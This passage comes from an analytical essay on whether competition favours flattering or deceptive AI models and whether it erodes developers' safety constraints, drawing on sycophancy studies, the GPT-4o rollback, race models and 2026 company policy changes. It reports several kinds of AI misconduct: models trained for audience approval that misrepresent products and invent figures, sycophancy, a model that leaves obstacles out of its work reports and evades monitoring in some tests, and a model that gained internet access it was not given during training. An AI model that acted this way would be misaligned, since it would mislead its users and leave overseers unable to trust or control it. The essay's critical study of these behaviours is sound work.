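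Pilgrim and colleagues also included the control that Vallinder and Hughes lacked. In ten more runs, they eliminated selection by removing agents at random and copying random survivors. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent, apparently because Claude's rewriting tended to improve the instructions. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but if it was real, rewriting could account for about half of the gain in the market that penalized errors. In the market that charged for words, selection would have had to overcome the effect of rewriting.

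That market had no customers who could leave. A real arithmetic service that got nine out of ten answers wrong would lose customers who checked its answers but might keep those who didn't.

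## Whether flattery and deception help AI models win users

People who can't check an AI system's answers have to judge them by how good they seem, so Hendrycks expects systems that merely seem useful to win adoption. A system could seem better than it is by flattering its users or telling them falsehoods. "Models that flatter or deceive spread more" is a trait-advantage hypothesis, but it is vague because it doesn't specify which rivals the models are compared with or who chooses between them. "Spread" could also mean that training makes a behavior more common, that a company releases the model, or that customers switch to it. Researchers have tested parts of the hypothesis since 2025, and in April of that year OpenAI accidentally ran its own test on ChatGPT users.

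### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win three kinds of contest. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social-media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

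Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters. Each character, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, had a short biography. The model in training wrote two versions of each text, and every character commented on both and picked one. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the version that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the characters' comments.

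El and Zou then matched each trained model against its untrained original on new products, candidates and articles, and had GPT-4o check the texts for several problems. These are the results for text feedback:

| Contest | Model | Win rate against the original | Problem | Share of texts before training | Share after |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
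| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented numbers | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented numbers | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented numbers | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented numbers | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The campaign statements also contained more populist language, and the posts contained more encouragement of unsafe behavior. El and Zou call this trade of honesty for success "Moloch's Bargain".

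The paper's abstract makes the gains in sales and votes appear to come with more deception than they did. It reports a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3 percent increase in sales, but the 14 percent is the relative change from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of Llama's pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the one that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

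El and Zou use "disinformation" to mean any number that isn't in the source, whether or not it is true. In one example, a trained model changed the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from "at least 78" to 80. In an example of misrepresentation, a pitch for a watch case called the material silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

### Whether the false claims won the votes

False claims and votes could have increased together without the false claims winning any votes, just as hearts that pump also thump. We can estimate the most that deception could have contributed. Suppose that a text with a false claim always beats a text without one, and that every other pairing is a coin toss. If the trained model makes false claims in a share $p_t$ of its texts and the original does so in a share $p_o$, the trained model's win rate is

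$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_t - p_o}{2}$$

For Llama's sales pitches, this comes to 50.2 percent, but the actual win rate was 55.9 percent. For Qwen's social-media posts, it comes to 51.6 percent, but the actual rate was 57.5 percent. So even on this generous assumption, misrepresentation explains only about 3 percent of Llama's gain in sales, and invented numbers explain only about a fifth of Qwen's gain on social media, the largest in the table. Unless GPT-4o overlooked many false claims, most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgments on only 20 texts per problem, which is too few to rule out that it overlooked many.

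In two rows of the table, deception and success did not rise together. Llama's posts won more often although they contained fewer invented numbers, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in success.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each member lived in a city. The trained models again beat the original models, usually by more than before. Misrepresentation and populist language also rose again. But on average, invented numbers in campaign statements did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

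The training method itself may have made false claims more common. In rejection fine-tuning, the model imitates the better of two texts. If a share *p* of texts has some trait, and texts with the trait beat texts without it with probability *q*, then the trait's share among the winners is

$$p' = p + p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

Even a trait that always wins can't quite double its share in one round. Yet under rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's posts with invented numbers more than doubled, from 1.7 to 4.0 percent. The excess may be noise, because results from the three runs of the check ranged from 3.2 to 5.0 percent. It could also mean that the model did more than reproduce the winning posts in proportion. Perhaps the audience liked posts with specific figures, and the model learned to include figures without learning to copy them accurately. The errors would then be a by-product of selection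 for specific figures.

El and Zou showed 38 people 49 pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, very close to the simulated 55.9 percent. El and Zou did not run a direct test, which would show buyers the same pitch with and without the word "silicone".

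This is good evidence that the simulated audience predicted which descriptions people would like. But at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6 percent, only about one of the 49 trained descriptions would have been deceptive, so the test can't show how people respond to deception. The participants also never received the products. Someone who pays for a silicone case and gets a plastic one can return it and write a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalize fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge.

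### How people rate a flattering system

Researchers have tested flattery on people more directly, usually under the name sycophancy, which covers excessive agreement as well as praise. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants.

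In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of or criticized the writer's behavior. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

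Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also trusted the approving system more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. But they were about 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends.

The experiments compared flattery with disapproval, and most people would rather not hear that their behavior was morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Their results support the claim that people prefer a flattering system to a harshly critical one, but companies are unlikely to sell a harshly critical system.

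In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled systems: one that agreed with them, one that presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the agreeable system, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging system were more likely to praise its objectivity.

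In a three-week study with 1,364 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people tire of flattery. People who talked with the agreeable system every other day felt increasingly understood by it, and they continued to rate their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral system did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. But three weeks is short, and the researchers assigned each person a system, so nobody could switch to a competitor.

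The measured harm may also depend on what the agreeable system is compared with. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people blamed the other party no more, and considered that party's perspective no less, after one conversation with the agreeable system than after one with the neutral system. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have come from the critical system pushing people toward an apology.

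Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a more realistic rival, an ordinary assistant without special instructions. They also gave GPT-5.4-mini a personality that put accuracy first, a mildly flattering one and a strongly flattering one. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82 percent of the time, the ordinary version 60 percent and the strongly flattering one 9 percent.

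About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 got feedback on their emails from one. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it had instructions to stay respectful. But Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the ordinary assistant and either flattering version. With only about 50 people per version in each study, they could easily have missed a small advantage. The ordinary assistant also already sided with users' stated views 72 percent of the time on one benchmark, so extra flattery may have had little to add.

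### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. The company admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what went wrong in training and testing.

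During one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

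This can happen even if no one wants a flattering model. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs ratings score the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If the thumbs ratings have weight *a* and the main signal has weight 1 − *a*, the frank answer scores 0.7 − 0.2*a* and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.3*a*. Training favors the frank answer when *a* is below 0.4 and the flattering one when *a* is above 0.4. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the new signal.

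Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was "slightly off", mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good test results and user feedback, and it decided to release the model.

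OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. One user on OpenAI's forum complained of "absurd, unearned praise" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*. OpenAI was also concerned that the model had validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could endanger their mental health.

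*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines posts by ChatGPT users, who reacted to flattery in different ways. Some no longer knew which answers to believe because ChatGPT would agree with anything. Others valued the affirmation, including one who wrote as a mental health professional. But people who post about a product aren't a representative sample of its users, and the posts can't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT.

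### Selection by training, by the company and by users

Three selection processes were at work in this case, and flattery did not do equally well in all of them.

In training, the variants are possible answers, and the reward signals determine which kinds become more common. If OpenAI's explanation is right, training made flattery more common. The experiment by El and Zou is also a case of selection in training. They describe it as market competition, but the audience's votes only determined which texts a model would imitate, and no customers switched from one seller to another.

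When a company chooses among versions, the variants are whole models. OpenAI chose the flattering version on April 24 and dropped it four days later. The model's behavior hadn't changed, but OpenAI had new evidence about it. Before the release, OpenAI had mainly test scores and the reactions of a few users. Afterward, it could also see how the model behaved with everyone else. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behavior even when users' ratings looked good. If it kept that promise, later flattering versions faced a less favorable environment, as dark moths did when the air cleared.

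Cheng and colleagues claim that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy. The withdrawal counts against this claim, at least for extreme sycophancy. Milder forms are harder to notice and have lasted longer. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. One of the models was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update.

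When users choose among products, a model gains if people adopt it, stay with it and recommend it. OpenAI replaced the model people were already using with the flattering GPT-4o, then replaced that version days later, so users did not choose it in this sense. OpenAI published no figures on how many people joined or left during those days, and so short a period might not have shown much.

The three processes are easy to confuse because the same thumbs-up can affect both training and the company's choice, and can also look like a sign of customer loyalty. But a person can enjoy an answer and later cancel the subscription. Suppose a flattering assistant gets a thumbs-up for 60 percent of its answers and a frank one for 50 percent, but the flattering one loses 3 percent of its customers every month and the frank one 2 percent. A comparison of ratings would favor the flattering assistant, but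 after two years it would have kept 48 percent of its original customers and the frank one 62 percent. The real figures could just as well favor flattery, and finding out would require data on how long customers stay.

The hypothesis needs a separate verdict for each environment:

| Environment | Specific claim | Verdict | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on users' approval | Flattering answers become more common | Supported, mainly by OpenAI's own explanation | Train the same model with and without the thumbs signal |
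| Training on a simulated audience's votes | False claims cause most of the gain | Refuted, unless the checks missed many false claims | Compare the same text with and without a false claim |
| People's ratings and stated preferences | Flattery beats criticism or neutrality | Supported for up to three weeks | Let participants switch systems over several months |
| People's ratings and stated preferences | Extra flattery beats an ordinary assistant | Not supported, but the studies were small | Repeat the comparison with many more people |
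| A company's choice among versions | The more flattering version wins | Refuted as a general rule by the April 2025 withdrawal | Track which versions companies release once they test for sycophancy |
| Users' choice among products | Flattery or deception wins customers and keeps them | Untested | Offer similar customers products that differ only in this trait, and see who stays |

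## Whether competition removes constraints at AI developers

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model in April 2025 because it decides for itself what to release. A company or government that fears falling behind its rivals may feel it has less choice. Hendrycks claims that weaker constraints help AI systems spread. Competitive pressure suggests a similar claim about developers, which is that those with looser constraints on their AI will outcompete stricter ones. They could take customers, staff and money from the stricter developers, or the stricter developers could loosen their own rules first because they expect such losses.

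### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of developers who cut safety to finish first. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

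Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Safety can change a score by at most 1, so skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, and skimping on safety mostly does when *μ* is small.

Suppose that two teams compete, that *μ* and *e* both equal 1, and that neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. Either team could do better by cutting its safety to 0.9 while the other stays at 1, because its chance of winning would rise to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54.

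Once both teams have reached 0.5, neither gains by cutting safety further. A team that dropped to 0.4 would expect 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, which is less than the 0.25 it gets by staying at 0.5. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. Each team now expects half of what it expected when both were completely safe, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50 percent.

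The general result for *n* teams comes from the same comparison. A small cut *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{which means}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

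If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and his coauthors also work out what happens when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can afford only as much safety as its lead allows, which is the lead divided by *e*. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give for a few cases:

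| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Capability matters twice as much (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The model therefore implies that the risk rises when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capability. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to plan for an average position, but one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a winner who beat many rivals is unlikely to be weak. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the risk is 3.0 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent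 for five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest teams could lower the risk by merging, building trust or jointly agreeing to hold back. They also suggest steering research toward methods that offer little reward for cutting corners.

Like Fisher's sex-ratio argument, this is mathematics whose conditions may or may not hold. The most important condition is that dropping a precaution always makes a team faster, because the score subtracts *s* from *c*. This condition is the trait-advantage hypothesis. A real developer might lose time by dropping a precaution if its AI then damaged the developer's systems, or if customers refused to use the product. The model also has no regulators, and the race happens only once.

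Even in the model, competition can be dangerous when the more careful team wins. In the first row of the table, where teams know only their own capability, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, while a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. The first team is more careful and still wins, by 0.4 to 0.2, but both teams are less careful than they would have been without the race.

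### Losing and expecting to lose

Strict rules can become rarer through selection among companies or through adaptation. Selection happens when one kind of rule makes the companies that have it grow faster than companies with another kind. Adaptation happens when a company changes its own rule.

Suppose an industry has ten companies of equal size, eight of them strict. If three of the strict companies relax their rules on the same day, the strict share of the industry falls from 80 to 50 percent, although no company has lost a customer. If instead no company changes its rules, but strict companies grow by 10 percent a year and loose ones by 50 percent, the strict share falls to about 54 percent after four years and 46 percent after five. In the Price equation, changes in companies' rules belong in the transmission term and the difference in growth belongs in the selection term.

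The three companies that relaxed their rules may have been right that they would otherwise lose, but their decision isn't evidence of that. They may have overestimated how much customers care about speed. And if every strict company relaxes its rules in advance, none will be left to show whether a strict company could have survived.

The two processes also call for different remedies. Companies that relaxed their rules out of fear might restore them quickly if they trusted their rivals to do the same. If strict companies have already gone bankrupt, the survivors would have to agree to adopt rules they never had.

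### Institutions that need fewer people

Competition could also reduce people's influence without making anyone's AI less obedient. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depend on them. A company that needs workers has to pay them, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, competition will favor institutions that rely less on people. Those institutions then have less reason to serve people, who also have less power to make them do so.

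On this account, the losses reinforce each other. For example, people who lose their wages have less money to spend on influencing politics, and a government that no longer needs their taxes may be slower to protect their incomes. Kulveit and his coauthors think this could end in catastrophe even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system is hostile to anyone.

Their argument contains several trait-advantage hypotheses, which have to be tested separately:

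| What competes | Trait | How the trait would help | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Using AI in place of workers and managers | Lower costs and faster decisions | Similar companies that keep people in charge grow just as fast |
| States | Relying less on citizens for taxes, administration and defense | More money and military power with fewer concessions | States that keep citizens involved do at least as well |
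| Books, videos and ideas | Being made by AI | Cheap to produce and easy to tailor to each person | Audiences keep choosing human work when both are on offer |

The argument also depends on three other premises. The first is that AI becomes a good substitute for people in nearly all important work, because people who remain essential somewhere can still bargain. The second is that voters, shareholders and governments fail to use the power they still have. The third is that institutions serve people mainly because they need those people.

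The last of these is only partly true. Democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, because those people vote and the law entitles them to the money. Norway's government earns enough from oil to rely less on its taxpayers, yet it still serves them well, unlike the governments of some other oil states. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Kulveit and his coauthors could reply that such institutions developed when states needed their citizens, and that nobody knows how long they would last if states stopped needing them.

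*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that both this argument and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh assume technological progress continues without interruption while people are gradually disempowered. Uninterrupted progress is another auxiliary premise, and a doubtful one if disempowerment causes serious disorder. AI companies need chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society whose economy or government was breaking down might stop providing them.

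*Gradual Disempowerment* partly answers this criticism, because its argument doesn't require any single transformative advance. If progress stalled after AI became able to replace most workers, companies could keep replacing them with existing systems. If it stalled earlier, people would keep much of their leverage. The criticism therefore makes the timing of a stall more important, but it doesn't refute the claim that competition rewards institutions that need fewer people.

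### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2026 the two leading American developers changed their constraints several times. Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment.

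Anthropic's explanation for narrowing its safety pledge closely resembles the argument in *Racing to the Precipice*. The company wrote that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted by Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that Anthropic also told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

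This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders expected a strict pledge to make them fall behind competitors, but not that the pledge had done so, since a promise to pause slows a company only when it has to pause. Anthropic also wasn't being driven out of business, so in the terms used above, it adapted to competition without having been outcompeted. By the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures from its stock-market filing in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

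The reason Anthropic gave may also be incomplete. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think the company simply broke its word. They may be right even if its forecast was correct.

### Restrictions and withheld releases at OpenAI

OpenAI tightened some of its constraints in the same year. On September 1 it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

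In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model that meets the same threshold, to ordinary paying users. It kept the protections it had built for Astra, so in this case a constraint spread to a mass-market product along with the capability. But the release may also be a sign of competitive pressure, since OpenAI first reported this level of danger in September and was selling a model that reached it to the public within two months. Which reading is better depends on how well the protections work.

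In late September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17.

OpenAI's safety report on the new model makes it hard to say whether the delay fixed the problem. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not the version OpenAI withheld, so they don't show whether OpenAI improved that version enough to meet its September standard or lowered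 the standard.

### Interrupted and postponed training

OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models after finding on September 20 that one of them had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, and now trains such models offline. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company built an "offline world" of stored web pages for them to practice on. OpenAI thinks live access is unnecessary for training, so the new rule may be the kind of constraint that can survive even fierce competition because it puts the developer at little disadvantage.

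OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that some of the company's new constraints slow its model releases, namely requiring safety cases and stronger evidence that models behave well throughout training. This supports the claim that strictness takes time, which is the first step in the argument that strict developers lose. The next step, that slower developers lose customers or influence, needs other evidence.

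Anthropic has since postponed training as well, announcing at the end of November that the first stage of training for its next model would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would be half of a three-month gap.

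Anthropic's slowdown is harder to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom than OpenAI's September pause, which followed a failure that OpenAI could hardly ignore. Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's October filing as a sign that it wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did, but a month later it slowed down alone, at least for a few weeks. Part of the work protects Anthropic's trade secrets from theft, though, so the company may also have had a commercial reason.

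In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but he thinks competition can also raise standards, through a "Race to the Top" that counteracts it. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

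Amodei's claim is also a trait-advantage hypothesis, applied to a different environment. A practice that loses customers could still help a company hire. But interest in a practice doesn't show that companies adopted it, and Amodei is defending the strategy of the company he runs. Testing his claim would require finding out whether rivals adopted practices more often after losing candidates over them.

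### Choosing examples and explaining revenue

A reader can support almost any view of competition by choosing the right event from 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by Mowshowitz, describes an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic's disappointing choices, including the dropped pledge, huge deals for computing power, and spending on AI that speeds up AI research. Amodei answered with choices that had disadvantaged the company, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, but they aren't representative samples of the company's decisions and don't include what would have happened had it decided differently.

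Revenue doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. The looser policy may have contributed, but growth had been faster before under the same policy. Mowshowitz mentions several possible causes of the slowdown, including unpopular models, a strong rival in Astra, rules about retaining customers' data and the time of year. Any effect of the pledge would have to be separated from the effects of all these.

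There are also few companies, so chance could have a large effect, as in the population of ten organisms. A lucky research result or a failed training run could outweigh a real advantage or disadvantage of strict rules.

An accident might not give careful AI developers an advantage over careless ones, because it could hurt both equally. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. When regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, they did not ground its rivals' planes, but governments might restrict every advanced AI model after a disaster caused by one.

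The way voting power is divided can protect a rule that costs a company money from some shareholder pressure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust will generally elect a majority of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily replace the company's leaders for being too cautious, but they can still sell their shares, and customers can still leave.

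### A comparison that would test the claim

The claim that competition removes constraints is too vague to test until someone specifies the constraint and the customers. One testable version is that businesses buying AI agents won't wait for a delayed model, so a developer that withholds a model for two months because of the model's behavior loses more of these customers than a similar developer that releases on time.

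A researcher with access to sales records could estimate how many customers OpenAI lost by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The researcher would compare businesses that depended on OpenAI's most capable models with those that used only its cheaper ones, before and after September. If departures rose from 2 to 5 percent a quarter in the first group and from 2 to 4 percent in the second, the delay would account for about 1 percentage point of the first group's 3-point rise. Even this estimate could be wrong, because Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considers the best model then available, may have attracted the most demanding customers even without the delay.

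A better test would be to offer randomly chosen customers the same model at the same price, but with tighter restrictions for some. If customers with the tighter version left no more often over a year, that would count against the hypothesis for restrictions of that kind. The experiment couldn't measure how much constraints slow research, so someone would also have to compare how long developers with strict and loose constraints take to reach the same capability with similar staff and computing power.

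To show selection among companies, researchers would then have to follow the ones that lost customers. They would have to show that strict developers ended up with less money, fewer research staff or less influence over later models because of their rules. If strict developers instead relaxed their rules while still growing, that would be adaptation, and the researchers could ask what the companies had expected and whether sales records supported those expectations.

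Nobody can run such an experiment on states. Amodei argues that democracies can't simply stop developing powerful AI because authoritarian states might build it first, and the main competitors he has in mind are the United States and China. Two competitors are too small a sample to generalize from, so a forecast about them has to rest on more specific evidence, such as how far apart they are, whether each can verify what the other is doing, and how much a given safety rule would slow them down.
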